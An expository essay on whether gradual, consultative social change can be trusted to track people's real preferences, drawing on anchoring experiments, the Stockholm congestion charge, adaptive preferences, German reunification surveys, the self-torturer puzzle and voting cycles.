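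A simple model in Tufano's paper shows how this can happen. If b is a person's valuation and p is the market price, then after each round

new b = b + θ(p − b)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Take θ = 0.5 and a group of three people who start at £2, £4 and £9. The middle valuation is £4, so after one round they are at £3, £4 and £6.50, and they eventually all arrive at £4. Another group that happens to start at £3, £6 and £8 arrives at £6 in the same way. Each group might conclude that it had discovered what the drink was worth.

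This is a problem for gradual change because a society usually sees only its own history. A country might vote on its working week every year, publish the results, and find after ten years that nearly everyone agrees on 33 hours. That agreement may reflect what people want, or only where the early votes happened to fall. Several regions could test this by starting from different points, ideally without hearing each other's results, though that would be difficult in practice. If they all approached 33 hours, that would be much better evidence of what people want than agreement within one region.

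Experiments have also found signs of an underlying preference. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (2016), Isoni, Brooks and colleagues gave 204 people a lottery ticket with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before the first round, half of them predicted the price in another group by choosing from a list of mostly high ranges, and the other half chose from a list of mostly low ones. The lists contained no information about the ticket, yet the average market price in the first round was £10.19 in the high groups and £6.90 in the low groups. By the eighth round, the averages had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, closer to the ticket's average payout of £3.45, and the gap between them had shrunk by about 40%. Isoni and colleagues estimated that if the rounds went on, the gap would settle at £1.60. They concluded that people probably have underlying preferences of some kind, but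 that irrelevant influences can have a lasting effect on them.

It is also unclear how much experience people need before their preferences can be treated as settled. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (2009) that some market experience removed preference reversals, but further experience produced the opposite inconsistency. People strongly tended to lower their bids after bad outcomes and were little influenced by prices. An observer who stopped the experiment after the original reversals disappeared, but before the opposite ones emerged, would have thought that people had discovered their true preferences. Similarly, if a policy happens to go badly in its first year, people may turn against it even if they would like it in an ordinary year.

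### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

If early prices can have a lasting influence, the first proposal people consider might matter a great deal. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the highest fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They clearly ranked products of the same type but apparently had little idea what the products were worth to them.

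Lack of experience might explain this, so Ariely and colleagues tested something people could experience fully before pricing it. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 participants through headphones, then had some consider whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. Everyone then priced further tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each, and heard a tone whenever a randomly drawn payment was above their price. The 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group wanted 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer tones. Their prices showed no sign of converging over the nine trials, although everyone was pricing the same sounds and most people heard some of them again.

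The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with tones ten times as long, 90 students named one price for each of three lengths. These were the average prices:

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tone first | $3.78 for 100 seconds | $5.56 for 300 seconds | $7.15 for 600 seconds |
| Longest tone first | $5.16 for 600 seconds | $3.65 for 300 seconds | $2.01 for 100 seconds |

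The two groups' opening prices were fairly close, even though one group was pricing a tone six times as long. Both groups then adjusted sensibly from their opening prices, so the people who had started with the short tone wanted over 50% more for the same 300 seconds of noise.

A country that first discusses losing one hour of work, then five, then ten may therefore value the five-hour cut quite differently from a country that starts with ten. The first country's answers would look consistent at every step, because people remember their earlier answers and try to make the next one fit. Giving people several starting points might not solve this. In another experiment, everyone heard three different suggested payments while pricing three sounds, and the first suggestion influenced the third price more than the most recent one did.

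The effect also persisted in markets where 53 students bid against each other in small groups. Bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in groups that had started from 10 cents stayed well below those in groups that had started from a dollar.

After the tones, the students also ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, but their starting number had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seemed to know how unpleasant the noise was and to be unsure how to convert that into money. This partly supports the idea of a settled preference. But the choice between "noise and 50 cents" and "neither" is also a ranking, and that one did depend on the starting number. The length of the working week involves the same kind of trade-off, between time and income. People may know that they like free time and like money, and still have no settled view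 on how much of one they would give up for the other.

When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), the starting number had much less influence. Tufano had also tried starting prices from 5 pence to £1.25 in his vinegar markets, and they made no significant difference. He suspected this was because he had asked people to accept or reject each price on a list instead of naming their own. If so, offering people definite options might make a consultation's results less arbitrary, though it wouldn't stop people from following each other afterwards.

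Laboratory experiments differ greatly from a change in how people live. The participants were mostly students, the sums were small, and the sessions were short, from about 25 minutes for most of the noise experiments to a little over an hour for Isoni and colleagues' work with lottery tickets. People have more reason to think hard about their working week than about a few cents for listening to a noise. They also have longer to learn, but so much else changes in the meantime that it may be harder to tell what they have learned.

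### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge is a better guide to how people learn from a real policy. In autumn 2005, polls suggested that just over a third of residents supported a plan to charge drivers for entering or leaving the inner city. The trial ran from January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed the boundary, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and queues became much shorter. When the charge stopped, most of the traffic came back.

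The city held a referendum that September, and about 53% of voters, not counting blank ballots, voted to keep the charge. The national government brought it back permanently in August 2007. Over the next few years, support rose to around 70%.

By the time of the vote, residents had lived without the charge, with it, and without it again, all within nine months. Few voters get such a good chance to compare. The obvious explanation for the shift is that many of them had misjudged what the charge would do. Geertje Schuitema, Linda Steg and Sonja Forward surveyed residents before and after the charge began, and reported in 2010 that people thought it had reduced congestion, parking problems and pollution more than they had expected, and had raised their travel costs less. If this changed their minds, they didn't need to discover a new preference. They had presumably always wanted shorter queues,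 and now they knew that the charge would deliver them.

But several other explanations fit the same polls. Support for road charges often falls as the starting date approaches, so the polls of late 2005 may have measured a temporary low. People may also have got used to the charge, and would then have come to accept it even if it had done little good. After the referendum, a new government decided to spend the revenue on roads, which made the charge more attractive to parties that had opposed it. That decision came too late to affect the vote, but it may explain some of the later support.

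People can't explain why they changed their minds if they don't remember doing so. In his talk *How to Solve Traffic Jams* (2012), Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the evaluation, described an attempt to ask people why they had changed their minds about the charge. More than half of them were confident that they had liked it all along. To get the reasons that Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting, researchers would have had to ask people before, during and after the trial.

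People who lived through the trial didn't all come to the same view. Many of the surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most of those rejected the charge. Their residents had experienced the same trial, but they had different journeys to make and different interests. If the decision had depended on those municipalities as well as the city, the charge might have been rejected.

Stockholm introduced the charge at full strength for a limited time and then switched it off. Because the charge could be undone, opponents had less to fear from trying it. A more cautious charge of one or two kronor would have led hardly anyone to leave their car at home, so voters would have seen a fee and no benefit. For changes that only work above a certain size, a temporary full-scale trial probably teaches people more than a permanent small step.

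### Changes that people can't sample

Stockholm's residents wanted much the same things from a journey before and after the trial. The philosopher L. A. Paul considers harder cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting a durian for the first time, teach people what something is like when nothing else could. Some also change what people care about. Paul calls an experience *transformative* when it does both, and her main example is having a first child. She argues that people can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining how each option would be for them and picking the better one. They don't know what parenthood will be like, and becoming a parent will change the preferences they judge it by.

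One reply is that we can ask parents. Paul compares this with asking vampires whether to become a vampire. They may all say that it's wonderful and that they would never go back, but they are judging by vampires' tastes. The comparison seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because parents' reports about tiredness, money and time are useful to somebody whose preferences haven't changed yet. They are much less useful for deciding whether it is good to become someone who thinks having children is worth those sacrifices.

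Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a similar problem in *Big Decisions* (2006). A big decision, in her sense, changes the person who makes it and can't be undone. The person knows they are making it and goes on thinking about the option they rejected. One of her examples is a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy, though his earlier self would have been horrified. We couldn't settle which self was right by waiting longer or running more surveys, because each might hold his view steadily.

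Small steps are also of little use when an option has no smaller version. Looking after a friend's baby for a weekend teaches people something about nappies and sleep, but very little about being a parent. Other changes can be tried on a small scale, but the results are misleading. Someone who takes a year off while everyone else works may feel lonely and lose status. If nobody worked, they would have company, and status might no longer come from work. But during their year off, they can still use shops and hospitals that other people staff. A trial with a few volunteers could therefore make a world without work look either worse or better than it would be.

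People sometimes approach a new value gradually. Ammann discusses Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration*, in which a person works towards valuing something they can't yet fully appreciate. Somebody who finds classical music dull might take a course because they suspect they are missing something. Each lesson gives them a slightly better grasp of what they were looking for, so small steps suit aspiration. But they end up with a preference they didn't have at the start. Averaging their opinions over the whole course would give too much weight to the weeks when they didn't yet understand the music.

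A defender of fixed preferences could say that this person always wanted pleasure and has merely found a new source of it. Ammann considers this objection using the similar case of a man who learns to love poetry. The objection may be right in some cases, but if the only fixed preference is for something as general as pleasure, a planner can't use it to decide how long the working week should be, or whether to abolish work.

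### Levitt's coin tosses

People who can't judge a change in advance might sensibly stay as they are. In *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt tested whether they do so too often. He set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin to settle questions ranging from whether to dye their hair to whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

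Nobody had to follow the coin toss, but across all the questions, people who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails. Among people with important decisions, those who got heads also reported being happier after six months.

The coin toss matters because comparing people who made a change with people who didn't would prove little. Those who quit their jobs, for example, might have had better offers waiting. The coin landed at random, so the heads and tails groups should have been alike at the start. Suppose the heads group ends up 0.5 points happier on a ten-point scale (an invented figure). If heads led an extra quarter of the group to make a change, and the coin affected happiness only through those changes, they must have raised happiness by 2 points each on average.

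If undecided people judge their options without bias, they should do about equally well on average whichever they choose. Levitt's result suggests that the people he studied waited until the case for change was stronger than it needed to be. If voters are similar, consulting them before every step and stopping when they hesitate will tend to end the process too early, and they won't find out what they missed.

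However, the participants were far from typical, since they had chosen to visit a website connected with the *Freakonomics* books and were willing to let a coin influence their lives. The estimate applies only to people whose decisions the coin changed, not to people who were confident that they should stay where they were. Not everyone answered the later surveys, and people who were pleased with a change they had made may have been more likely to reply. Participants also rated their own happiness, so some may have been justifying what they had done. Levitt tried to check this by surveying friends or relatives whom the participants had named. Their answers agreed with the participants', but they may have been repeating what the participants had told them.

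Six months is also a short time to judge the end of a marriage or a career. And the participants were deciding mainly about their own lives. When a country abolishes a form of work, the people who were sure they wanted to keep it have to live with the change too, and Levitt's results don't suggest they would be happier.

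## When preferences adapt to whatever world arrives

Voters who like a thirty-hour week after five years of it may just be used to it, and might have come to like a thirty-five-hour week just as much. This casts doubt on premise 4, which requires that the change itself doesn't shift preferences in ways people would reject.

### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides that they are green and fit only for louts. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) to explain what he calls *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster is criticizing the utilitarian idea that a good policy is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only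 because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter, explains that in Elster's account the fox adjusts its preferences unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. This differs from a Stoic or a Buddhist deliberately learning to want less. Elster also sees a practical problem for anyone who tries to govern by people's wants. If preferences adapted without limit, every policy would end up satisfying people, so their preferences couldn't guide the choice between policies.

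The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems feasible, so measures of satisfaction understate their hardship. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived.

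In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them about it, after which they began to demand water and electricity. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, and not only at how satisfied they are.

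A government that dislikes what people say could abuse this conclusion by calling their preferences adaptive and ignoring them. People may also keep quiet about hardship because they see no point in complaining, even though they haven't changed their minds. Still, someone who introduces a change in small steps and checks only whether people are content after each one could easily make the mistake Sen described.

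Elster's fox adapts to going without grapes he can't reach, but people also get used to improvements. Someone who never missed having a car may find life without one unbearable after ten years of driving.

### When the world and the preference move towards each other

The earlier model of small steps assumed that the world moves a fraction h of the way towards people's preference at each step, while the preference stays still. Now suppose the preference also moves a fraction a of the way towards the world. If the world starts at 0, the preference starts at 100, and both fractions are 0.1, then after one step the world is at 10 and the preference at 90. After two steps they are at 18 and 82, and after three at 24.4 and 75.6. They converge on 50.

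To find the meeting point for other values, consider the sum

a × world + h × preference

At each step the world rises by h times the gap, which adds ah times the gap to this sum. The preference falls by a times the gap, which takes the same amount away. The sum therefore never changes. Once the world and the preference are equal, their common value must be

(a × world + h × preference)/(a + h)

where "world" and "preference" are the starting values. With a = 0.1, the results are:

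| Fraction h per step | Where both end up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 9 |

The more slowly the world changes, the closer it ends up to the old one. People are equally content in all three cases because by the end they want exactly what they have, so a survey would not show that people in the slow society had given up nine tenths of what they originally wanted. The outcome depends only on the ratio of h to a, so slow change does no harm if preferences adapt much more slowly still.

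A small h also reduces the error from moods, so there is a trade-off. The table uses the earlier example of a 40-hour week, an original preference for 30 hours and independent moods of 5 hours, with a still at 0.1. It shows the sum of the squared distance between 30 hours and the final week and the variance from moods, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Fraction h per step | Final week without moods | Squared distance from 30 hours | Variance from moods | Total |
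|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 hours | 0.8 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| 0.5 | 31.7 hours | 2.8 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 33.3 hours | 11.1 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 35.0 hours | 25.0 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 0.02 | 38.3 hours | 69.4 | 0.3 | 69.7 |

When preferences stayed still, h = 0.1 looked like a sensible compromise. Here it does slightly worse than jumping to whatever people want each day, and the best value is a little under 0.4. If preferences adapt ten times more slowly, with a = 0.01, the best value falls to about 0.1. The right pace therefore depends heavily on how fast preferences adapt, which nobody knows for most of the preferences that matter.

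The table is only a rough guide, because the variance formula assumes that a passing mood has no lasting effect on preferences, but with adaptation it does. A gloomy week shortens working hours a little, people start getting used to the shorter hours, and when the gloom lifts their preference doesn't return all the way. With h and a both at 0.1, each mood permanently shifts the meeting point by a twentieth of the mood's size. Some of these shifts cancel out, but after 400 independent moods the total drift is typically as large as one mood. Smaller steps reduce this drift but don't eliminate it.

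The model is too pessimistic if some part of a preference doesn't adapt. People probably never get used to being thirsty, for example. Suppose the preference also moves 1% of the way back to its original value of 100 at each step. With h and a at 0.1, the world and the preference first come close together a little above 50. They then rise slowly together, covering half of the remaining distance about every 140 steps, until both reach 100. In this version, gradual change eventually gives people what they originally wanted. But the gap between what they have and what they want is small for most of that time, so they might well stop halfway, believing they had finished.

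### When something else moves the world

In the model so far, the world changes only because people want it to. Competition between firms, a changing climate or a determined government can also change it, regardless of what people want. Suppose such a force moves the world by a constant amount v each year, while preferences close a fraction a of the gap between them and the world.

Suppose that competition lengthens the working week by 12 minutes every year. People's idea of an acceptable week moves a tenth of the way towards the actual one each year, and they protest if the actual week is 3 hours longer than they find acceptable. The gap is 0.2 hours after the first year and 0.38 after the second. It grows more and more slowly, because a larger gap produces more adaptation, and it levels off when a year's adaptation equals a year's change. That happens at

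v/a

which is 0.2/0.1, or 2 hours. Fifty years later the week has gone from 40 hours to 50, and people have never felt that it was more than about 2 hours too long. Nobody has protested.

At 24 minutes a year, the gap would level off at 4 hours, so people would protest in the fourteenth year, when the week was 45.6 hours long. People eventually protest if the pace exceeds *a* times the threshold for protest (18 minutes a year in this example). Any slower change can continue indefinitely without protest.

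Larger steps make such a change easier to catch. If the working week grew by 4 hours every 20 years, the average pace would still be 12 minutes a year, but the first increase would exceed people's threshold. Small steps let people react before much has changed, but they can be too small to provoke a reaction.

### How quickly preferences move

Researchers can rarely measure how fast preferences adapt to a society, because people usually have some influence on their society. Germany is a partial exception. The Allies divided it in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans in each part wanted, and average incomes in the two parts were almost the same before the war. East Germans then lived for decades under a government that provided for nearly every need. In October 1990, they received West Germany's political and economic system almost at once.

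In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used Germany's division and reunification to study how a political system affects what people want from the state. A large household survey asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security in five situations, including unemployment, illness and old age. After allowing for differences such as age, income and occupation, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans in 1997 to give the state all or most of the responsibility. By 2002 the probability for East Germans had fallen by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question.

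If the gap kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would disappear about 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln looked only at people who had answered in both years, and attributed about two thirds of the shrinkage to individuals changing their minds. They attributed the rest to older people dying and younger ones taking their place. A rough calculation from their figures puts the total rate in the models above at about 3% to 11% of the gap per year.

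The system may not have caused all of the original difference. About 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone had caused the difference, individuals' preferences would have stayed the same after reunification, but the difference shrank. This shows that preferences respond to the system people live under, but not how much of the original difference the system caused. The age pattern is stronger evidence of the system's influence. The East–West difference was between 21 and 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, compared with 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had spent only their childhood and early teens in the old system. Self-interest also explains some of the overall difference, about a quarter of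 which disappeared after accounting for public money that flowed to the poorer eastern regions.

The 2017 survey repeated the same questions, and the forecast of 20 to 40 years now looks too optimistic. Only the difference over unemployment had narrowed significantly since 2002. Among people who had answered all three times, East and West Germans were, on average, not significantly closer together than in 2002. On support for the sick, East Germans were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to favor the state. Young adults born in the 1990s with a parent from the East also tended to favor the state more on some questions, although they had never lived under the old system.

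Part of a preference seems to adapt within ten or fifteen years, while another part lasts for life and sometimes passes to the next generation. A single constant rate of adaptation doesn't fit this pattern. But reunification was sudden, and there was no slowly reunified Germany to compare it with. The surveys also don't establish that the East Germans of 1997 preferred a strong state merely because they were used to one. They were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how people's lives go, which they might have learned for themselves or been taught in school for political reasons.

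Expectations can adapt much faster than this. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counting how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week. People commented more when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, especially when cold weather was colder than usual or hot weather was hotter. But if a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people there no longer found it worth mentioning. They seemed to compare the weather with their memories of two to eight years earlier, mostly two to four.

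The weather apparently still affected people's mood after it had stopped surprising them. Moore and colleagues also used software to score how positive or negative the language was in posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks made the language more negative, and the researchers found no sign that this effect had faded after five to ten years.

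If people compare today with the weather of four years ago on average, and the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year, the present will seem only 0.2 °C too warm, however hot it gets. In a more careful projection for the rest of this century under very high emissions, Moore and colleagues estimated that people would find 26% of years cooler than expected, although the country would become far hotter. The threshold in the model of a world that moves by itself should therefore be read as a threshold for noticing a change, and a society can stay below it while the harm grows.

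The study has several limitations. Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and the words in their posts measure mood only crudely. The estimates of how quickly people get used to heat are less precise than those for cold. Floods and storms may stay remarkable for much longer than ordinary temperatures. People who know they will vote on their working hours every year may also keep better track of them than they would of the weather, which nobody expects to be asked about.

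### Whose preferences should count

In the first model, slow change looks like a loss if we judge the result by what people wanted at the start, but not if we judge it by what they want at the end. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses how to choose in such cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate. He had spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and knew that becoming a parent would probably change what he valued.

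Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self is in charge but will soon hand over to the next one. He argues that it must give some weight to future selves, because its decisions affect them, but may be allowed to give itself slightly more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. He doesn't think these duties determine the exact weights.

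The weights can easily decide the matter. Suppose that someone values their 40-hour week at 6 and a 30-hour week at 3, but would value the 30-hour week at 9 after getting used to it. If they keep the 40-hour week, they will go on valuing it at 6. Let x be the weight of the future self, so that the present self has 1 − x. Switching is then worth

3(1 − x) + 9x = 3 + 6x

and staying is worth 6. Switching is better only if x is more than a half, so a person who gives their present self even slightly more weight should stay as they are.

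This calculation assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale, which is hard to check. It also treats the whole future as one self. If each of the next forty years had an equal vote instead, the later preference would nearly always win. A planner who could make people love anything could then justify any change by how much they would love it afterwards, which is the problem of unlimited adaptation again. So the weight of a later preference should presumably depend on how people came to have it.

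Pettigrew notes that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future. The problem is harder for societies in at least one respect, because their earlier and later preferences belong partly to different people. A woman who works long hours for her future self will be around to enjoy the result, whereas today's voters may never meet the people who adapt to what they choose.

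One cautious rule would require that people want a change beforehand and still want it after living with it. This would protect them from a planner who relied on adaptation to win them over. But it strongly favors the status quo, since a change that people dislike in advance is never tried, even if they dislike it because they have adapted to the way things are now.

### Attachment to the present

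Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check for this kind of attachment. They were writing about objections to making people more intelligent, but their method applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who opposes an increase should also consider a decrease. If they think both would make matters worse, they should explain why the present level is better than those nearby. If they can't, their judgment may be due to *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for how things already are.

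A voter in a country with a 40-hour work week who rejects both a 39-hour and a 41-hour week apparently believes that 40 is exactly right. Few lengths could be better than both a slightly shorter and a slightly longer one, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the country had arrived at such a length by chance.

Sometimes people have a good reason to reject change in both directions. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, so changing it would have costs and no obvious benefit. A change can also be too risky if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. The reversal test is less informative about very large changes, because it isn't surprising if the best level lies between two distant extremes. For example, a voter doesn't need a special reason to reject both a 10-hour and an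 80-hour working week.

Another explanation is that people have adapted to 40 hours, in which case it is no coincidence that 40 hours suits them. But 35 or 45 hours could also suit them after a few years. Their attachment to 40 hours is a reason to count the one-time discomfort of adjusting to a change, but not to expect that the change will leave them permanently worse off.

Bostrom and Ord developed a second version of their test partly to deal with such transition costs. To apply it to working hours, suppose longer commutes add five hours to everyone's week, and the country cuts working time from 40 hours to 35 to compensate. Years later, faster trains remove the extra travel. If people don't want to return to 40 hours then, the cut was probably worth making even without the longer commutes.

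This version works less well when preferences adapt strongly. Bostrom and Ord consider that people might by then have got used to the idea of the original intervention, but they think this would make no important difference in the case of intelligence. It might make a difference for working hours. By the time the faster trains arrive, people have lived with a 35-hour week for years, so their refusal to give it up could simply be attachment to what they have become used to.

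### Telling learning from adaptation

A better test is whether people make the same choice regardless of the order in which they experience the options. Suppose a country randomly assigns half its towns to a 30-hour week for five years while the rest stay at 40 hours. The towns then swap for another five years, and everyone votes on which they prefer. If most people choose whatever they have at the time, they have adapted. If most choose 30 hours, even in towns that have just spent five years at 40, they have probably learned something about what suits them. They might also choose whichever they had first, just as people in the noise experiments were influenced by the first prices they considered.

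Elster sets a similar condition for preferences that are really a person's own. Someone who prefers one option to another may become indifferent between them, but their preference shouldn't reverse merely because the options open to them have changed. The fox fails this condition if he would prefer the grapes to other food when he can reach them, but the other food when he can't.

Bostrom and Ord describe a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group of customers already had much more reliable electricity than the other. In the group with reliable electricity, 60.2% chose the service they had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable electricity, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable option. Adaptation would produce this pattern,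 but most of these people had presumably never tried the alternative for long. Some may have been wary of the unknown, and the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had recently moved from one kind of service to the other would give more useful answers.

Stockholm's residents did better on this test because the congestion charge was switched off when they voted for it, so they weren't just endorsing what they currently had. East and West Germans are a harder case. They came to the same institutions from different starting points and still disagreed 27 years later, so neither adaptation nor learning had brought their views fully together.

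Even agreement from both sides doesn't prove learning, since a national advertising campaign could push every town towards the same answer. A swap is also impossible for changes that nobody can undo, or that take longer than a lifetime to get used to. It also helps to measure how people are doing without asking what they prefer, as Moore and colleagues did with mood. If people say they are happy with longer working hours while their sleep and health keep getting worse, they have probably adapted only in what they say and expect.

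Another test is whether people endorse how their preference changed. If somebody explained to the fox that he dislikes the grapes only because he can't reach them, he might well want them again. A person who came to love classical music by taking a course can learn exactly how that happened and love it just as much. The women in Andhra Pradesh also seem to pass, since learning more about their situation made them dissatisfied, and they presumably wouldn't have wanted to forget what they had learned.

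People may also adapt to the process of change, and approve of it afterwards for the same reason they approve of the result. Asking them beforehand avoids this problem, but they may not yet understand what they are judging.

Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father could have dreaded becoming boring and still agreed that living with a child was a fair way to have his mind changed. People can often say in advance which influences they would accept, even when they can't judge where those influences will lead. Most would probably accept first-hand experience and open argument, and reject constant advertising or the removal of every alternative. If a country recorded such answers before it shortened the working week, it could later check which of these influences had changed people's preferences. The later vote would deserve more weight if the new preference came mainly from experience, but people's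 original answer should still count if they had merely lost any realistic way back to 40 hours.

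## How accepted small steps can lead to an unwanted result

A country could record what its people want, let them live with each change, consult them fairly before the next one, and still end up with a society that nearly everyone dislikes. According to Premise 6, people who approve every step also approve the result. This can be false even if nobody's preferences change.

### The self-torturer

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting, which earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, though he can easily distinguish settings that are far apart. Before each decision, he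 may try all the settings.

Every week he has a good reason to turn the dial up, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. If he turns it up every week, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in terrible pain for the rest of his life. He would then gladly return all the money to have the device switched off.

His preferences form a loop. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Chrisoula Andreou stresses that such preferences can cause trouble without changing. The man's ruin is therefore not caused by fluctuation, drift or adaptation in his preferences.

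The loop depends on treating a harm too small to feel as no harm at all. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) explains how defenders of standard choice theory, which forbids loops, can object to this. Another $10,000 matters less to the man as he gets richer, while each increase in the current may do him about the same amount of harm. At some setting, the next increase must therefore harm him more than the money helps him, even if he can't feel it. Economists reason the same way when they work out how much pollution a society should allow.

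In an invented example, let the value of setting n to him, compared with setting 0, be

30√n − n

where the first term is the benefit of the money and the second is the harm from the current.

| Setting | Value compared with setting 0 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 200 |
| 225 | 225 |
| 400 | 200 |
| 900 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −51 |

He should stop at 225. He loses only about 0.001 units by going on to 226, which nobody could notice. He never loses much more than half a unit on any of the 775 steps from 225 to the end, but he loses 276 units in total.

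Some philosophers deny that any particular step has to be a mistake. Budolfson describes a case that supports them. Someone starts at the best setting and is offered $10,000, just once, to go one setting higher. Many people would think it reasonable to accept, even knowing that the higher setting is very slightly worse overall. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the mistake in the whole pattern of choices. They compare it with writing a book, where no particular hour of work is necessary but a writer who skips every hour will never finish.

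On either view, approving each step doesn't mean approving their combined result. Andreou extends the puzzle to a community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries whose production causes cancer. One more month of production doesn't significantly affect anyone's health, but decades of production do. A transformed society could lose other things in the same way. Suppose each new AI service saves people an hour a week and removes one ordinary reason to talk to a neighbor. After thirty such services, people might be lonely enough to want to give them all up, even though the value they place on company hasn't changed.

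### Majorities that change from step to step

Votes can also lead somewhere unwanted when everyone notices every effect. In this invented example, three equally large groups of voters rank four ways of organising work:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | B | A | D | C |
| Group 2 | C | B | A | D |
| Group 3 | A | D | C | B |

The country starts with A. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins the first vote. Groups 2 and 3 then replace B with C, and groups 1 and 3 replace C with D. A majority has approved each change, yet every voter likes D less than A. No voter's ranking changed or contained a loop. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when votes concern several issues at once, whoever sets the order of the votes can usually reach almost any outcome through a series of majority votes. Someone who plans a gradual transition and decides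 which step people consider next would have this power.

A step can also remove the people who would have resisted a later one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In an imaginary country, 51 religions each have 1% of the population, and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they accept a ban on Taoism, and later bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. If those three groups then have no reason to defend religious freedom, the atheists outnumber the remaining believers 49% to 48% and can ban Zoroastrianism too.

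Alexander also mentions the simpler danger that people give up their ability to resist. If they let the government monitor all communication, they may have no way to organise against whatever it does next. Such a step could pass a fair vote, but it undermines premise 5, which requires that people can stop or undo later steps.

### The Gandhi pill

In Alexander's main example, each step changes the person who takes it. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He might well accept a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. He can then accept the same offer repeatedly. He decides that he can safely take five pills, because he is sure he will still live as a pacifist at 95% of his original reluctance.

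However, when Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill. He cares a little less about pacifism, so dropping to 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If every version of Gandhi accepts losing another five points, he will eventually take a hundred pills and kill everyone he meets.

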